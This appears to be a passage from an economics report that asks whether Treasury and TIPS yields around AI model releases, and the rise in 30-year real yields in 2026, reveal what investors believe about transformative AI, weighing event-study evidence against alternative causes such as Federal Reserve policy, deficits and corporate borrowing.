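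Studies of education also suggest that people invest more in their future when they expect to live longer. Huntington's disease is an inherited illness that reduces life expectancy to around 60. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey found that people who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In Sri Lanka, deaths in childbirth fell sharply between 1946 and 1953, and Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney found that each extra year of life expectancy raised years of schooling by 3%.

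This evidence supports the first step of the argument, that people invest less in a future they do not expect to see. It is weaker support for the effect on bond yields, because none of the studies measures an interest rate. A student who expects a short career also has less to gain from a degree, whatever they think about saving money. The studies may understate the response to extinction risk, since people with heirs have a reason to keep saving even if they expect to die early.

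Fear of nuclear war is a closer parallel, because everyone faces the risk at once. The main study cited in the 2023 draft, Russett and Slemrod's *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, surveyed 431 Americans in 1990 and, as its title indicates, linked less fear with more saving. Slemrod also compared 19 rich countries in the 1980s and found that the more fearful ones tended to save less. The draft introduces this evidence by stating that people who thought nuclear war more likely saved more, which looks like a slip, since it would contradict the theory the evidence is meant to support.

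The draft also reports a positive correlation between US saving and the Doomsday Clock, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' estimate of how close the world is to catastrophe. If the researchers counted minutes to midnight, saving was higher when the danger seemed lower, which also supports the theory. But saving rates and Cold War tensions both changed for many other reasons, and a comparison of 19 countries cannot separate the effect of fear from the effects of other differences between the countries.

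The evidence that markets reacted to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 comes only from share prices. Finer found that companies with headquarters within reach of the missiles in Cuba lost more of their value than others. Burdekin and Siklos concluded from share prices in the United States, Canada and Mexico that investors thought nuclear war very unlikely. Finer's result suggests that investors can price a catastrophe that would destroy some companies and spare others. Extinction would destroy them all, and an investor who correctly predicted it would have no time to use the profit.

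## How bond yields react to new AI models

Economists can test investors' beliefs about AI by watching bond yields when AI companies release new models. This is more direct evidence than historical data on growth and saving. If a release changes what investors expect from AI, and those expectations affect interest rates, yields should move. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi have found that long-term yields tend to fall around releases, whereas the Ramsey rule predicts that good news about growth will raise them.

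### How an event study works

An event study measures how prices change around many similar pieces of news. Studying a single AI model release reveals little, because inflation figures and Federal Reserve decisions also move yields. Suppose unrelated news typically moves a yield by 30 basis points over six weeks, and a new AI model moves it by 10. The effect of one release would be undetectable, but over 30 separate releases, the unrelated movements average out to about 5 basis points in either direction (30 divided by the square root of 30), and the 10-basis-point effect starts to become detectable. This works only if unrelated news is no more likely to push yields down around releases than at other times.

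Andrews and Farboodi study bonds rather than shares because a new model can change the profits that shareholders expect but not the payments on a government bond. When they apply their method to the S&P 500 and the chipmaker Nvidia, share prices behave much the same around the release of new models as at other times.

### Thirty release dates

The July 2026 version of their paper covers Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the four labs whose models most consistently ranked near the top of Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. The sample runs from the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 to that of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. It contains 31 models but 30 dates, because OpenAI and Anthropic both released models on 14 March 2023. Sixteen of the dates are in 2025.

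Andrews and Farboodi measure yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it, and again with 30 days on each side. They start early because some people see a model before the public does. The longer windows contain 61 trading days each, or 1,830 in total. The whole period has only about 800 trading days, so most of the windows overlap.

A regression separates the overlapping effects. It treats the change in a yield on any day as

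change in yield = sum of α(j) for each nearby release + other news

where j is the number of trading days since the release, or minus the number of days until it. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, two trading days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1. With 15-day windows, the change in yields that day is α(0) + α(2) plus the effect of other news. The regression finds the values of α that best fit all the days together, and adding them up from α(−15) to α(15) gives the total change around a typical release. This assumes that every release has the same effect and that the effects simply add up. Andrews and Farboodi think an imperfect correction is better than ignoring the overlap.

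### Comparing releases with other dates

Yields on ordinary Treasury bonds fall by more than ten basis points on average at some maturities, and stay lower for about six weeks after a new AI model's release. Andrews and Farboodi use two methods to check whether the fall could be due to chance.

The permutation test repeats the regression 5,000 times, each time replacing the release dates with random trading days while keeping the number in each calendar year the same. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the real one if releases have no effect, so a small p-value suggests that the real change is not a coincidence. The test assumes that labs choose their release dates independently, which may be wrong if one lab rushes out a model in response to another's.

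The time-shift test avoids that assumption. It keeps the release dates fixed and shifts the whole series of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. The releases stay as clustered as they were, but no longer line up with the yields that followed them. The test requires 199 trading days of data after the last release, so it can use only the 22 dates up to early July 2025, which makes it less likely to detect a real effect.

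| Yield | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time shift, 15 days | Time shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-year Treasury | below 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| 30-year Treasury | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 10-year TIPS | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 20-year TIPS | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| All maturities, corrected | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

Andrews and Farboodi test twelve yields, so one might look unusual by luck. The last row corrects for this by comparing the largest movement in any of the yields with the largest movement that random or shifted dates produce. After this correction, the 15-day results are significant at the 5% level in the permutation test and at the 10% level in the time-shift test. The 30-day results are not significant in either test, although Andrews and Farboodi say they prefer the longer window.

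Testing two windows also makes it more likely that at least one will show a low p-value by chance. Andrews and Farboodi suggest doubling the smaller p-value to allow for this, which gives about 0.08 for the permutation test and 0.16 for the time shift. So the evidence that yields fall around releases in general is suggestive but fairly weak.

### Good and bad news about AI

Andrews and Farboodi judge whether each release impressed or disappointed people by using forecasts on Metaculus of when the first general AI system will appear. The system has to pass a demanding Turing test, control a robot and do well on tests of knowledge. The median forecast moved earlier around the dates of 17 releases and later around the other 13.

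Yields fall mainly around the 17 releases that brought the forecast closer. For this group, the corrected p-values with 15-day and 30-day windows are 0.007 and 0.04 in the permutation test, and 0.03 and 0.12 in the time-shift test. Yields do not move significantly around the other 13 releases.

A significant result in one group and an insignificant result in the other do not prove that the groups differ, especially when they are this small. A further test therefore ranks the 30 releases by how far the forecast moved and, separately, by how far yields moved. With 15-day windows, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.61 for ten-year TIPS and 0.58 for 20-year TIPS, so yields tended to fall most when forecasters brought their date forward most. The corrected p-value across all maturities is 0.003, but it rises to 0.44 when the window is 30 days on each side of a release.

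Oddly, yields do not rise when AI disappoints. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the 13 releases may not have been bad news overall. On another Metaculus question, about whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around these releases and by 1.3 points around the other 17. But nearly all of that difference comes from releases in 2022 and 2023, because forecasters were already more than 95% sure by autumn 2023.

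The fall in TIPS yields around the 17 releases is largest at short maturities. A belief about the economy of the 2040s should hardly affect a two-year bond, so part of the reaction probably reflects expectations about the next few years. This weakens a point Farboodi made about earlier results in MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, where she took the lack of large changes in short-term yields as a sign that investors expected AI's effects to come in a few years.

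### From yields to beliefs

Andrews told MIT Sloan that he had expected growth expectations to rise, if anything, and found the fall in yields "very, very surprising." Marginal Revolution posted the 2025 abstract of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* with the answer "No." Andrews and Farboodi instead argue that if AI news moves the price of assets unrelated to AI, investors must take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, whatever they expect it to do.

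The estimate of how much beliefs would have to change uses the real interest rate for years 11 to 20 ahead. On average, the change in this rate around a release is about 0.098 percentage points lower than its usual change at other times.

The Ramsey rule can translate the fall in yields into a change in investors' beliefs. With σ at 0.5, the value Andrews and Farboodi assume, each percentage point of expected consumption growth adds two points to the interest rate. A fall of 0.098 points could therefore mean that investors expect consumption to grow 0.049 points a year more slowly. It could also mean that they think an extreme outcome, either extinction or such abundance that nobody needs their savings, has become 0.098 points less likely each year, or it could reflect a mixture of the two.

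Andrews and Farboodi find that rates fall by about the same amount throughout the decade they examine. Greater uncertainty about growth would have lowered rates most for the more distant years, so this pattern suggests that uncertainty played little part. In their 2025 version, they cautioned that with so few model releases, they had little power to detect a small effect of uncertainty.

Added up over 30 releases, these seemingly small changes would lower expected annual growth by 1.47 percentage points, enough to reduce a 2% forecast to about 0.5%. Alternatively, they would lower the annual probability of an extreme outcome by 2.93 percentage points. Unless that probability rose between releases, investors must have initially put it at 2.93% or more, which implies at least a 26% chance within a decade. It seems unlikely that bond investors believed this in late 2022.

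Andrews and Farboodi also find these magnitudes surprisingly large. They discuss other possible reasons for the fall, including unequal gains, saving by the wealthy and safer government debt. They find little support for the safer-debt explanation, since the price of insurance against a US default shows no strong pattern around model releases.

Adding up the effects of successive releases raises a more general problem. Investors know that new models are coming, so yields should already reflect the progress they expect, and only surprises should move them. Yields would fall around release after release only if the surprises were consistently in the same direction. That can happen if AI repeatedly improves faster than investors expect, but it becomes less plausible the longer it continues.

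### Whether extreme outcomes could be the only cause

Extinction or extreme abundance would make ordinary Treasuries and TIPS equally worthless to their owners, so a change in the probability of either outcome should move both prices by the same percentage.

Suppose a Treasury bond that makes a single payment in twenty years costs $40 and a similar TIPS costs $55. If investors become 2% more likely to reach a future in which bonds still matter, the prices rise to $40.80 and $56.10, and their ratio does not change. But Andrews and Farboodi find that ordinary Treasuries gain more than TIPS around AI model releases, and the difference is at least marginally significant for bonds with nine or more years to maturity. Something besides the probability of an extreme outcome must therefore have changed. The most natural explanation is that investors expect less inflation in the long run.

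This result is less informative about real yields. Lower expected inflation could change the ratio by itself, because it would raise the price of ordinary Treasuries but not of TIPS. In principle, the fall in TIPS yields could still come entirely from a lower probability of extinction or extreme abundance.

### How the results changed between versions

In *Pricing Transformative AI*, the first version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) measured bond yields around 15 AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. They included DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, but left out 2025 because of that year's tariff announcements and other changes in US economic policy. In a September 2025 revision, they used medians instead of averages so that a few unusual releases would matter less. They also corrected the conversion of yield changes into beliefs, which had accidentally used data from a longer period.

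| | July 2025 | September 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Labs | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Fall in Treasury yields | above 12 basis points on average | median above 10 for most maturities | above 10 on average at some maturities |
| Implied fall in the annual probability of an extreme outcome | 0.132 points | 0.208 points | 0.098 points |

The implied change in beliefs per release is now less than half the corrected figure from September 2025. Some of the difference arises because the older calculation used ordinary Treasury bonds and interest rates five to ten years ahead, while the new one uses TIPS and a longer horizon.

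The September 2025 version also tested whether yields moved unusually far in either direction. Andrews and Farboodi had expected releases to cause large movements in no consistent direction, but the movements were of ordinary size and usually downwards. Their ordinary size counts against the idea that releases bring a lot of news about the long-run economy, because important news should make yields more volatile. The 2026 version does not repeat the test, but it does report that investors trade no more Treasury bonds than usual around releases.

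Only the older version covers 30-year TIPS, because the new one relies on Federal Reserve estimates that stop at 20 years. The median change in the 30-year TIPS yield had a p-value of 0.04 with 15-day windows and 0.11 with five-day windows.

### Open and closed models

In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) asked whether the pattern also holds for open-weight models. Developers of these models publish the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can run or modify the model on their own computers. The labs in Andrews and Farboodi's main sample usually keep their weights secret. Björkegren added models from Meta, Alibaba, the French lab Mistral and others, for a total of 24 closed and 23 open releases between November 2022 and August 2025.

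Yields fell around closed releases and rose around open ones. These are the estimated changes, in basis points, from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after it, compared with the general trend:

| Yield | Closed models | Open models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-year Treasury | −17.6 | +12.8 | 30.4 |
| 30-year TIPS | −9.6 | +6.8 | 16.4 |

The difference between open and closed models is the most reliable of these results, with a p-value of 0.02 for 30-year TIPS. The rise around open releases is less certain. Its p-value for TIPS is 0.17, and in several of Björkegren's checks it is hard to distinguish from the trend. In simulations, his 95% intervals contain the true value only about 91% or 92% of the time, so his margins of error are also slightly too narrow.

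Including open models makes the total effect of AI releases much smaller. On these estimates, the 24 closed releases together lowered the 30-year TIPS yield by 2.3 percentage points, but the 23 open ones raised it by 1.6 points. When Björkegren groups all the releases together, the average effect is close to zero. An investor who considered only closed models could conclude that AI had greatly lowered real interest rates.

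It is not clear why openness matters so much. Open and closed models use similar technology, so Björkegren suggests that investors may care more about how AI spreads and who profits from it. If any firm can adapt a model, for example, more firms may borrow to build their own computing systems, which would raise interest rates. Investors might also expect open models to bring faster growth or a greater risk of extinction. The yields cannot show which explanation is right.

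Open models also tend to be less capable, and many come from China. Björkegren found that neither a model's performance nor its distance from the best available model explained the difference in yields. Among open models, whether the developer was Chinese made no clear difference.

He also found no meaningful difference in how yields reacted to releases that brought the Metaculus forecast forward and those that pushed it back. This seems to contradict Andrews and Farboodi, but his sample mixes open and closed models, whose effects may cancel out. Among closed models alone, yields fell more when the forecast moved closer, although the estimate is extremely imprecise. When Andrews and Farboodi add 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their own sample, yields still fall around good news about AI, but the result is less significant.

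### Leaks before a release

In the July 2026 results, yields start to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a model's release. Leaks could explain part of this. METR, which evaluates AI models, had access to GPT-4.5 a week before the public did, and the British and American AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. On the betting site Polymarket, the odds of GPT-5 appearing that week began to rise four days before its release.

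Information that leaks before the window opens makes the measured effect too small, so it cannot create a false one. But a fall in yields that starts two or three weeks early could also be unrelated to AI.

In Björkegren's daily estimates for closed models, the 30-year TIPS yield is already 6.3 basis points lower two days before the release. It falls another 3.9 basis points over the next three trading days and then hardly changes. This later, faster fall is easier to attribute to the new model, but it accounts for less than half of the total decline.

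### Other news and the choice of dates

Silicon Valley Bank collapsed four days before the releases of GPT-4 and Claude 1, and bank failures send investors into government bonds. Andrews and Farboodi therefore repeat their analysis leaving out each date in turn, which makes little difference. Without certain combinations of two or three dates, yields still fall around good news about AI, but the fall is no longer statistically significant.

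They also control for surprises in economic data, expected stock-market volatility and the tone of economic news. The fall in long-term bond yields around the 17 good-news releases remains significant. These controls are imperfect because they may miss news that matters to bond investors, and because AI releases may themselves affect the stock market and the news.

Labs might also choose dates when other events regularly move yields. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4o the day before Google's main annual conference in 2024. Andrews and Farboodi compare the model releases with technology conferences, Federal Reserve meetings, Treasury auctions and the publication of data on inflation, jobs and retail sales. The fall in long-maturity yields around good news is still unusually large compared with any of these.

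Clustering is harder to deal with. Three of the six dates in 2023 are between 3 November and 6 December, so a single fall in yields that autumn could affect the estimate for all three releases. Andrews and Farboodi split their sample into three periods and find that yields fall around good news in each, which is somewhat reassuring. But the groups are tiny, with only three good-news releases in 2024.

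A model's release date depends partly on judgement, because labs often announce a model, offer a preview and open it to everyone at different times. Between the 2025 and 2026 versions of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi moved xAI's Grok 1.5 from 28 March to 15 May 2024. They also replaced the full release of o1 in December 2024 with its preview in September, and moved Gemini 2.0 from December 2024 to the end of January 2025. They measure yields over 15-day windows, so each change replaced the whole measurement period. The overall fall in yields remained after the changes, which suggests that it does not depend on any one of these choices.

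### Later extensions

Kung, Lustig and Paron found similar falls over shorter windows. Across 17 releases, the ten-year Treasury yield fell by 6.6 basis points over three days and 9.0 over fifteen. A shorter window leaves less time for unrelated news, so this result supports the view that the releases themselves affect yields.

PIMCO counted 43 days since January 2023 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI or DeepSeek released important models. On those days, the five-year real interest rate starting five years ahead fell by a total of about one percentage point, an average of 2.3 basis points a day. The rate rose by about one point over the whole period, so it must have risen by about two points on all other days combined. PIMCO attributes around half of the decline in long-term yields around releases to a lower term premium, which would leave the other half for changes in the interest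 rates that investors expect.

PIMCO published its analysis in mid-2026 but reported no significance test and did not separate 2026 releases from earlier ones. Andrews and Farboodi's data end in December 2025. Most of these results therefore come from the same few years of bond yields and many of the same releases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each study had used new data.

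## Why long-term real yields rose in 2026

Most research on AI model releases finds that yields fell after the releases, but almost all of the data is from before 2026. In 2026 the 30-year real yield climbed above 3%, and many investors blamed AI. They usually meant heavy borrowing by AI companies, which can push up yields whether or not anyone expects AI to transform the economy. Government deficits, the Federal Reserve and nervous bond buyers may also have contributed.

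### The yield since 2010

In February 2010, when the official series starts, the 30-year real yield averaged 2.16%. From 2012 to 2019 it stayed between 0.3% and 1.6%, according to FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*, a table from the St. Louis Fed's database. It turned negative early in the pandemic and reached its lowest monthly average in November 2021. The figures below are monthly averages up to 2025 and daily yields for 2026:

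| Date | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| January 2020 | 0.43% |
| November 2021 | −0.44% |
| November 2022 | 1.60% |
| October 2023 | 2.48% |
| September 2024 | 1.93% |
| May 2025 | 2.62% |
| 27 February 2026 | 2.43% |
| 31 July 2026 | 3.03% |
| 20 August 2026 | 3.02% |
| 5 October 2026 | about 3.4% (estimate) |
| 23 November 2026 | about 3.1% (estimate) |

More than half of the rise since the low came between November 2021 and November 2022, while the Federal Reserve was raising rates to fight inflation. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so excitement about it cannot explain that part of the rise. The yield rose another 0.9 points by October 2023. Over the next two and a half years, as AI improved greatly, it rose only a quarter of a point more, to 2.73% in May 2026.

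The latest climb in the 30-year real yield began from 2.43% on 27 February, its lowest daily level from January to May, according to Convextrade's *30Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *H.15 Selected Interest Rates* (2026) lists yields of 3.03% on 31 July and 2.96% on 4 August. The yield was back at 3.02% on 20 August, according to Kotok's *The Scott Bessent Trade* (2026). The US Treasury sold 30-year TIPS that day at 2.973%, the highest auction yield since October 2001, according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). However, the Treasury sold no new 30-year TIPS for more than eight of those years.

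The autumn figures in the table are estimates, calculated by subtracting August's breakeven inflation of 2.24% from the ordinary 30-year Treasury yield. That yield peaked at 5.66% on 5 October and was 5.30% on 23 November, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026), which gives real yields of about 3.4% and 3.1%. The 30-year real yield was probably still above 3% in early December, because the 10-year real yield had barely changed since mid-November. The 10-year real yield was 2.91% on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026), and slightly higher a few days later, according to Lange's *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (2026).

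### How much of the rise was inflation

Between 27 February and 31 July, the ordinary 30-year yield rose 0.64 percentage points, from 4.63% to 5.27%, and the real yield rose 0.60 points. Breakeven inflation therefore accounts for only about 0.04 points of the rise, which could come from differences between data providers.

Ten-year bonds show the same pattern. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) found in September that most of the increase in the 10-year yield since February had appeared in TIPS yields. *Interest Rate on 30-Year Bonds Hit 20-Year High* (Baker, 2026) found the same for 30-year bonds.

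News reports nevertheless blamed inflation. When the ordinary 30-year yield passed 5.61% on 29 September, The Straits Times' *US 30-year treasury yield rises to highest level since 2002* (2026) cited "inflationary angst" and heavy sales of company bonds. Both accounts can be right. If prices rise quickly now, investors may expect the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates until inflation returns to normal. They would then expect higher real rates for a few years, but not much more inflation over the next thirty. CBS News' *Why the bond market is freaking out* described investors' worries roughly this way.

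### Expected rate increases

Investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates. At the end of July, banks were lending to each other overnight at 3.63%, but a two-year Treasury yielded 4.28%. By 2 December the two-year yield had reached 4.86%.

But raising rates to fight inflation should have a limited effect on the 30-year real yield. If investors expect real short-term rates to be one point higher for three years, the yield on a 30-year TIPS rises by only about 0.15 points. For it to rise by 0.6 points, as it did between February and July, they would have to expect short-term rates to stay a point higher for around 15 years. Investors who believe that probably think the neutral rate has risen, or that governments and firms will keep borrowing heavily.

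Rate increases explain the autumn better. Here is how yields changed between 31 July and 13 November:

| Yield | 31 July | 13 November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-year real | 2.47% | 2.91% | +0.44 |
| 10-year ordinary | 4.75% | 5.15% | +0.40 |
| 30-year ordinary | 5.27% | 5.48% | +0.21 |

The November figures come from EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026) and Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Rises to 5.480% This Week* (2026). At these rates, the first ten years determine about half of a 30-year bond's yield, because the bond pays interest throughout its life. A 0.40-point rise in the 10-year yield should therefore raise the 30-year yield by about 0.20 points even if investors' views of later years don't change, and the actual increase was 0.21 points.

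So investors barely changed the rates they required for the years after 2036. They may have expected higher Federal Reserve rates, more borrowing or even a short AI boom before then. But the autumn increase is not evidence that they had become more confident of an economic transformation or more afraid of extinction in the 2040s.

### Borrowing by AI companies

By mid-August 2026, companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had sold almost $220 billion of bonds that year, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. Robertson reported that investors and analysts considered this a leading cause of higher yields, because buyers wanted higher returns to buy so many bonds. Vivek Paul of BlackRock described a "competition for capital" intensified by the AI build-out.

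The AI companies' borrowing is large for a handful of companies but small next to government borrowing. The US deficit is heading for $1.9 trillion this year, almost nine times what the AI companies had borrowed by mid-August. At that pace, the companies would sell about $350 billion of bonds a year. If investors expected this to continue for a decade, they would expect extra bonds worth around 11% of current US GDP. Auclert and colleagues estimate that debt worth 1% of GDP raises interest rates by 0.57 basis points, which implies a total effect of 6 basis points. The Congressional Budget Office assumes 2 basis points for the same amount of debt, which implies a total of 22.

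Those estimates treat company bonds like government debt and compare long-run states of the economy. Yields could rise further for a few months while buyers absorb a sudden surge of bonds. Even so, AI companies would have to borrow much more than they do now for their bonds alone to explain a lasting rise of 0.6 points.

In *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (2026), the economist Robin Brooks uses national saving and investment accounts to argue that AI did not cause the rise. Each part of the economy either saves more than it invests and lends the difference, or invests more than it saves and borrows. These balances add up to the country's balance with the rest of the world. During the technology boom around 2000, US companies outside finance became net borrowers, and for a few years their borrowing matched the whole US deficit with other countries. In the first quarter of 2026, these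 companies were still net savers, while the government was borrowing heavily.

Brooks's accounts are good evidence that US companies as a whole had not run short of funds, but weaker evidence about what moved yields. The data end in March, before most of the 2026 increase, and they combine companies that are borrowing for data centres with others that may be investing less because borrowing has become expensive. The accounts also record what has already happened, while a 30-year yield depends on what investors expect, so they could look much the same whether investors were worried about future deficits or future data centres.

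### Government deficits

A large deficit helps to explain why real yields are high, but it can explain the 2026 rise only if investors came to expect larger deficits or became less willing to finance them.

Baker suggests military spending as one possible reason. The war with Iran has been expensive, and President Trump has requested a military budget of $1.5 trillion, which is $600 billion (about 2% of GDP) more than the last one under President Biden. Christensen and Rudebusch cite Thomas Laubach's 2009 estimate that long-term real rates rise by about 0.25 percentage points for each 1% of GDP added to projected deficits. If investors expected Congress to approve the whole budget increase permanently and borrow to pay for it, yields would rise by about half a percentage point, most of their rise between February and July.

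But Christensen and Rudebusch also cite Gust and Skaperdas's survey of research, in which the effect is only 1 to 6 basis points. The same budget request would then add at most 12 basis points. Baker doubts that deficits raise interest rates directly, but thinks they might if investors expect the Federal Reserve to respond. He also suggests that investors want more compensation because US policy has become unpredictable.

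Real yields have risen abroad too, which makes a purely American cause less likely. Robertson reported that 10-year real yields in Britain and Germany were around their highest in more than a decade. France's deficit is about 5% of GDP and Britain's is 4%. Al Cattermole of Mirabaud Asset Management told Robertson that spending on defence, energy security and infrastructure mattered more in Europe than spending on AI.

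### Expected growth

If AI raised yields by making investors expect faster growth, their expectations must have changed a lot. Under the Ramsey rule with σ = 1, a rise of 0.6 percentage points in the 30-year real yield means that investors expect consumption to grow about 0.6 points faster every year for thirty years. Chow and colleagues' estimates from forecasters' surveys average about half a point of interest per point of growth, which would mean that investors expect growth to be about 1.2 points faster.

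Some investors think growth has played a part. Max Kitson of Barclays said the relatively strong US economy was an important influence, and share prices were at record highs in August while real yields were rising. Good news about growth explains this combination better than fear of deficits or extinction, which should lower share prices. But we would also expect it if a few technology companies were making enormous profits while the rest of the economy grew normally. Ashok Bhatia of the fund manager Neuberger put current growth at only 1.5% to 2%.

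The Dutch bank ING estimates that AI explains about a fifth of the recent rise in yields, mostly through expected growth. A fifth of the rise between February and July would be 0.12 percentage points. With σ = 1, investors would only have to expect annual growth to be about 0.12 points higher, close to the 0.1 points that the Congressional Budget Office already assumes AI will add. ING's estimate is therefore compatible with AI being a useful but ordinary technology.

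In mid-October, yields fell as investors worried about AI. The ordinary 30-year yield dropped by more than 0.18 percentage points in the six trading days to 22 October. Over the whole month, it fell by 0.33 points and the 10-year yield fell by 0.35, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Treasury Yields Fell as the Fed Held Rates Steady in October* (2026).

Doubts about AI would lower yields if they made people expect less growth or less borrowing by AI companies. But frightened investors often sell shares and buy government bonds, whatever has frightened them, so we can't tell from this episode which of these effects lowered yields. The episode also seems at odds with Andrews and Farboodi's finding that yields fall around the release of impressive new models. If yields fall on both good and bad news about AI, the two kinds of news must affect them in different ways.

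### A higher term premium

Investors may want more compensation for lending for thirty years. On 31 July, real yields were higher for longer maturities, at 2.19% for five years, 2.47% for ten, 2.82% for twenty and 3.03% for thirty. This pattern could mean that investors expect higher real rates in the distant future, perhaps because of AI, or that they want a larger premium on longer bonds.

There are good reasons for a larger premium. Kitson pointed out that central banks no longer buy bonds, as they did for much of the 2010s and during the pandemic. When the Federal Reserve signalled in 2013 that it would buy fewer bonds, the 30-year real yield rose from 0.48% in April to 1.50% in September. In September 2026, Michael Cloherty of CIBC Capital Markets told The Straits Times that long-term bonds looked cheap by historical standards, but that large bargain hunters had been absent for more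 than a month.

In August, the US Treasury announced unexpectedly large purchases of its own long-dated bonds. Buybacks leave investors with fewer long bonds to hold but should have no direct effect on economic growth, so the announcement was a small test of whether bond supply affects yields. The ordinary 30-year yield fell from 5.28% to 5.19% on 19 August, according to FRED, and Tipswatch reported a similar fall in the real yield. This suggests that supply does matter. But two days later the ordinary yield was back at 5.27%, so either investors doubted that the buybacks would make much difference or other news quickly outweighed them.

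### What news has moved the neutral rate

Christensen and Rudebusch try to separate some of these explanations for the earlier part of the rise. They measure the neutral rate using their four estimates of the real short-term rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead. They then add up only the changes in the neutral rate over the three days centered on each piece of relevant news.

The study uses 26 AI release dates from Andrews and Farboodi but corrects one of them, because Google's records show that Gemini 2.0 Flash came out on 11 December 2024, not at the end of January 2025. For government finances, the study selects 52 dates between 2020 and 2025, including election results, surprise deals in Congress and official estimates of what new laws would cost. It also examines meetings of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee.

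The changes below run from each model's lowest estimate, in 2020 or 2021, to 30 September 2025:

| Days included | Average change | Range across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| All days | +116 basis points | +96 to +147 |
| Around fiscal news | +23 | +17 to +34 |
| Around AI releases | −28 | −35 to −23 |
| Around Federal Reserve meetings | −23 | −39 to −6 |

Fiscal news accounts for about a fifth of the increase, and probably no more, because Christensen and Rudebusch deliberately included many dates with fiscal news. Even that effect is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The neutral rate fell around AI releases, and in three of the four models the fall is significant at the 10% level. Federal Reserve meetings don't explain the rise either, although nearly all of the long fall in yields before 2020 happened around them. Christensen and Rudebusch call the increase a puzzle and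 suggest looking at global causes, such as geopolitical tension and barriers to trade and investment.

On the 75 trading days around AI releases, the five-year real yield starting five years ahead fell by a total of about 63 basis points. The models attribute 23 to 35 basis points of that fall to lower expected short-term rates, which leaves around half for changes in two risk premiums, the term premium and the liquidity premium. PIMCO's estimate for long-term yields was similar.

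This evidence counts against the idea that the release of better models raised the neutral rate, but it doesn't rule out a slower effect. Investors might learn about AI from company earnings, rumours or using it at work, and Christensen and Rudebusch acknowledge that their method would miss this. Much of the increase in the neutral rate also came before ChatGPT was released, and their list has no AI dates for that period. Their data end in September 2025, so their study cannot explain any of the rise in 2026.

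A higher neutral rate would not fully explain the rise in the 30-year yield. The yield rose by 2.8 percentage points between August 2020 and September 2025, more than twice the average increase in the neutral-rate estimates. The rest must come from higher premiums or from rates that investors expect more than ten years ahead, which these models do not measure separately.

### What officials and economists think

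Federal Reserve officials have raised their estimates of the neutral rate but disagree about why. Michael Barr, who expects AI to increase investment and reduce saving, said in 2026 that he had already raised his estimate "modestly because of higher productivity." In 2024 another governor, Christopher Waller, had emphasised government deficits.

As a Fed governor, Stephen Miran argued, like current chair Kevin Warsh, that AI would hold down inflation and so allow lower rates. He also thought that tariffs were lowering the neutral rate by reducing the deficit. His later argument in the *Financial Times*, that high real rates reflect rapid growth to come, is hard to reconcile with a low neutral rate. The two views are consistent only if AI lowers inflation for a while before faster growth raises the neutral rate.

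In a February 2026 poll of academic economists by the Clark Center, a research centre at the University of Chicago, nearly 60% thought AI's effect on the neutral rate would be negligible. The poll was taken before the year's large rise in yields, so it shows that most respondents did not expect AI to cause such a rise, but it does not show what caused it.

### Data that would separate the explanations

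Each explanation predicts something that the others don't, or predict less clearly:

| Cause | What we should see |
|---|---|
| Federal Reserve rate increases | Real rates rise for the next few years but hardly change for the 2040s |
| Borrowing by AI companies | Real yields rise when these companies announce unexpectedly large bond sales |
| US government deficits | US real yields rise more than German ones, and Treasury yields rise relative to those of the safest companies |
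| Faster expected growth | Bond investors raise their own forecasts of consumption and short-term rates |
| Higher term premium | Yields for distant years rise, but investors' forecasts of short-term rates do not |

Researchers could test the second prediction now by repeating Christensen and Rudebusch's calculation with the dates of large AI bond sales. Companies often announce their plans in advance, so the test should use surprises in the size of the sales. National accounts for the rest of 2026 will show whether companies have become net borrowers, as they did around 2000.

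Matt King of the research firm Satori Insights thinks borrowing has been driving real yields up, and he expects them to keep rising until they choke it off. If AI companies cut their borrowing sharply and real yields stay above 3%, their bonds were probably not the main cause of the rise.

The last two causes in the table are the hardest to separate using market prices alone, and surveys of professional forecasters may miss what bondholders believe about AI. A regular survey could ask large bondholders what real short-term rate and consumption growth they expect in the 2030s and 2040s, and how likely they consider a boom or a catastrophe. If their expected rates rose with the 30-year yield, and they gave AI as the reason, that would be much better evidence than the yield itself.

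## What the 30-year real yield implies about the chance of transformative AI

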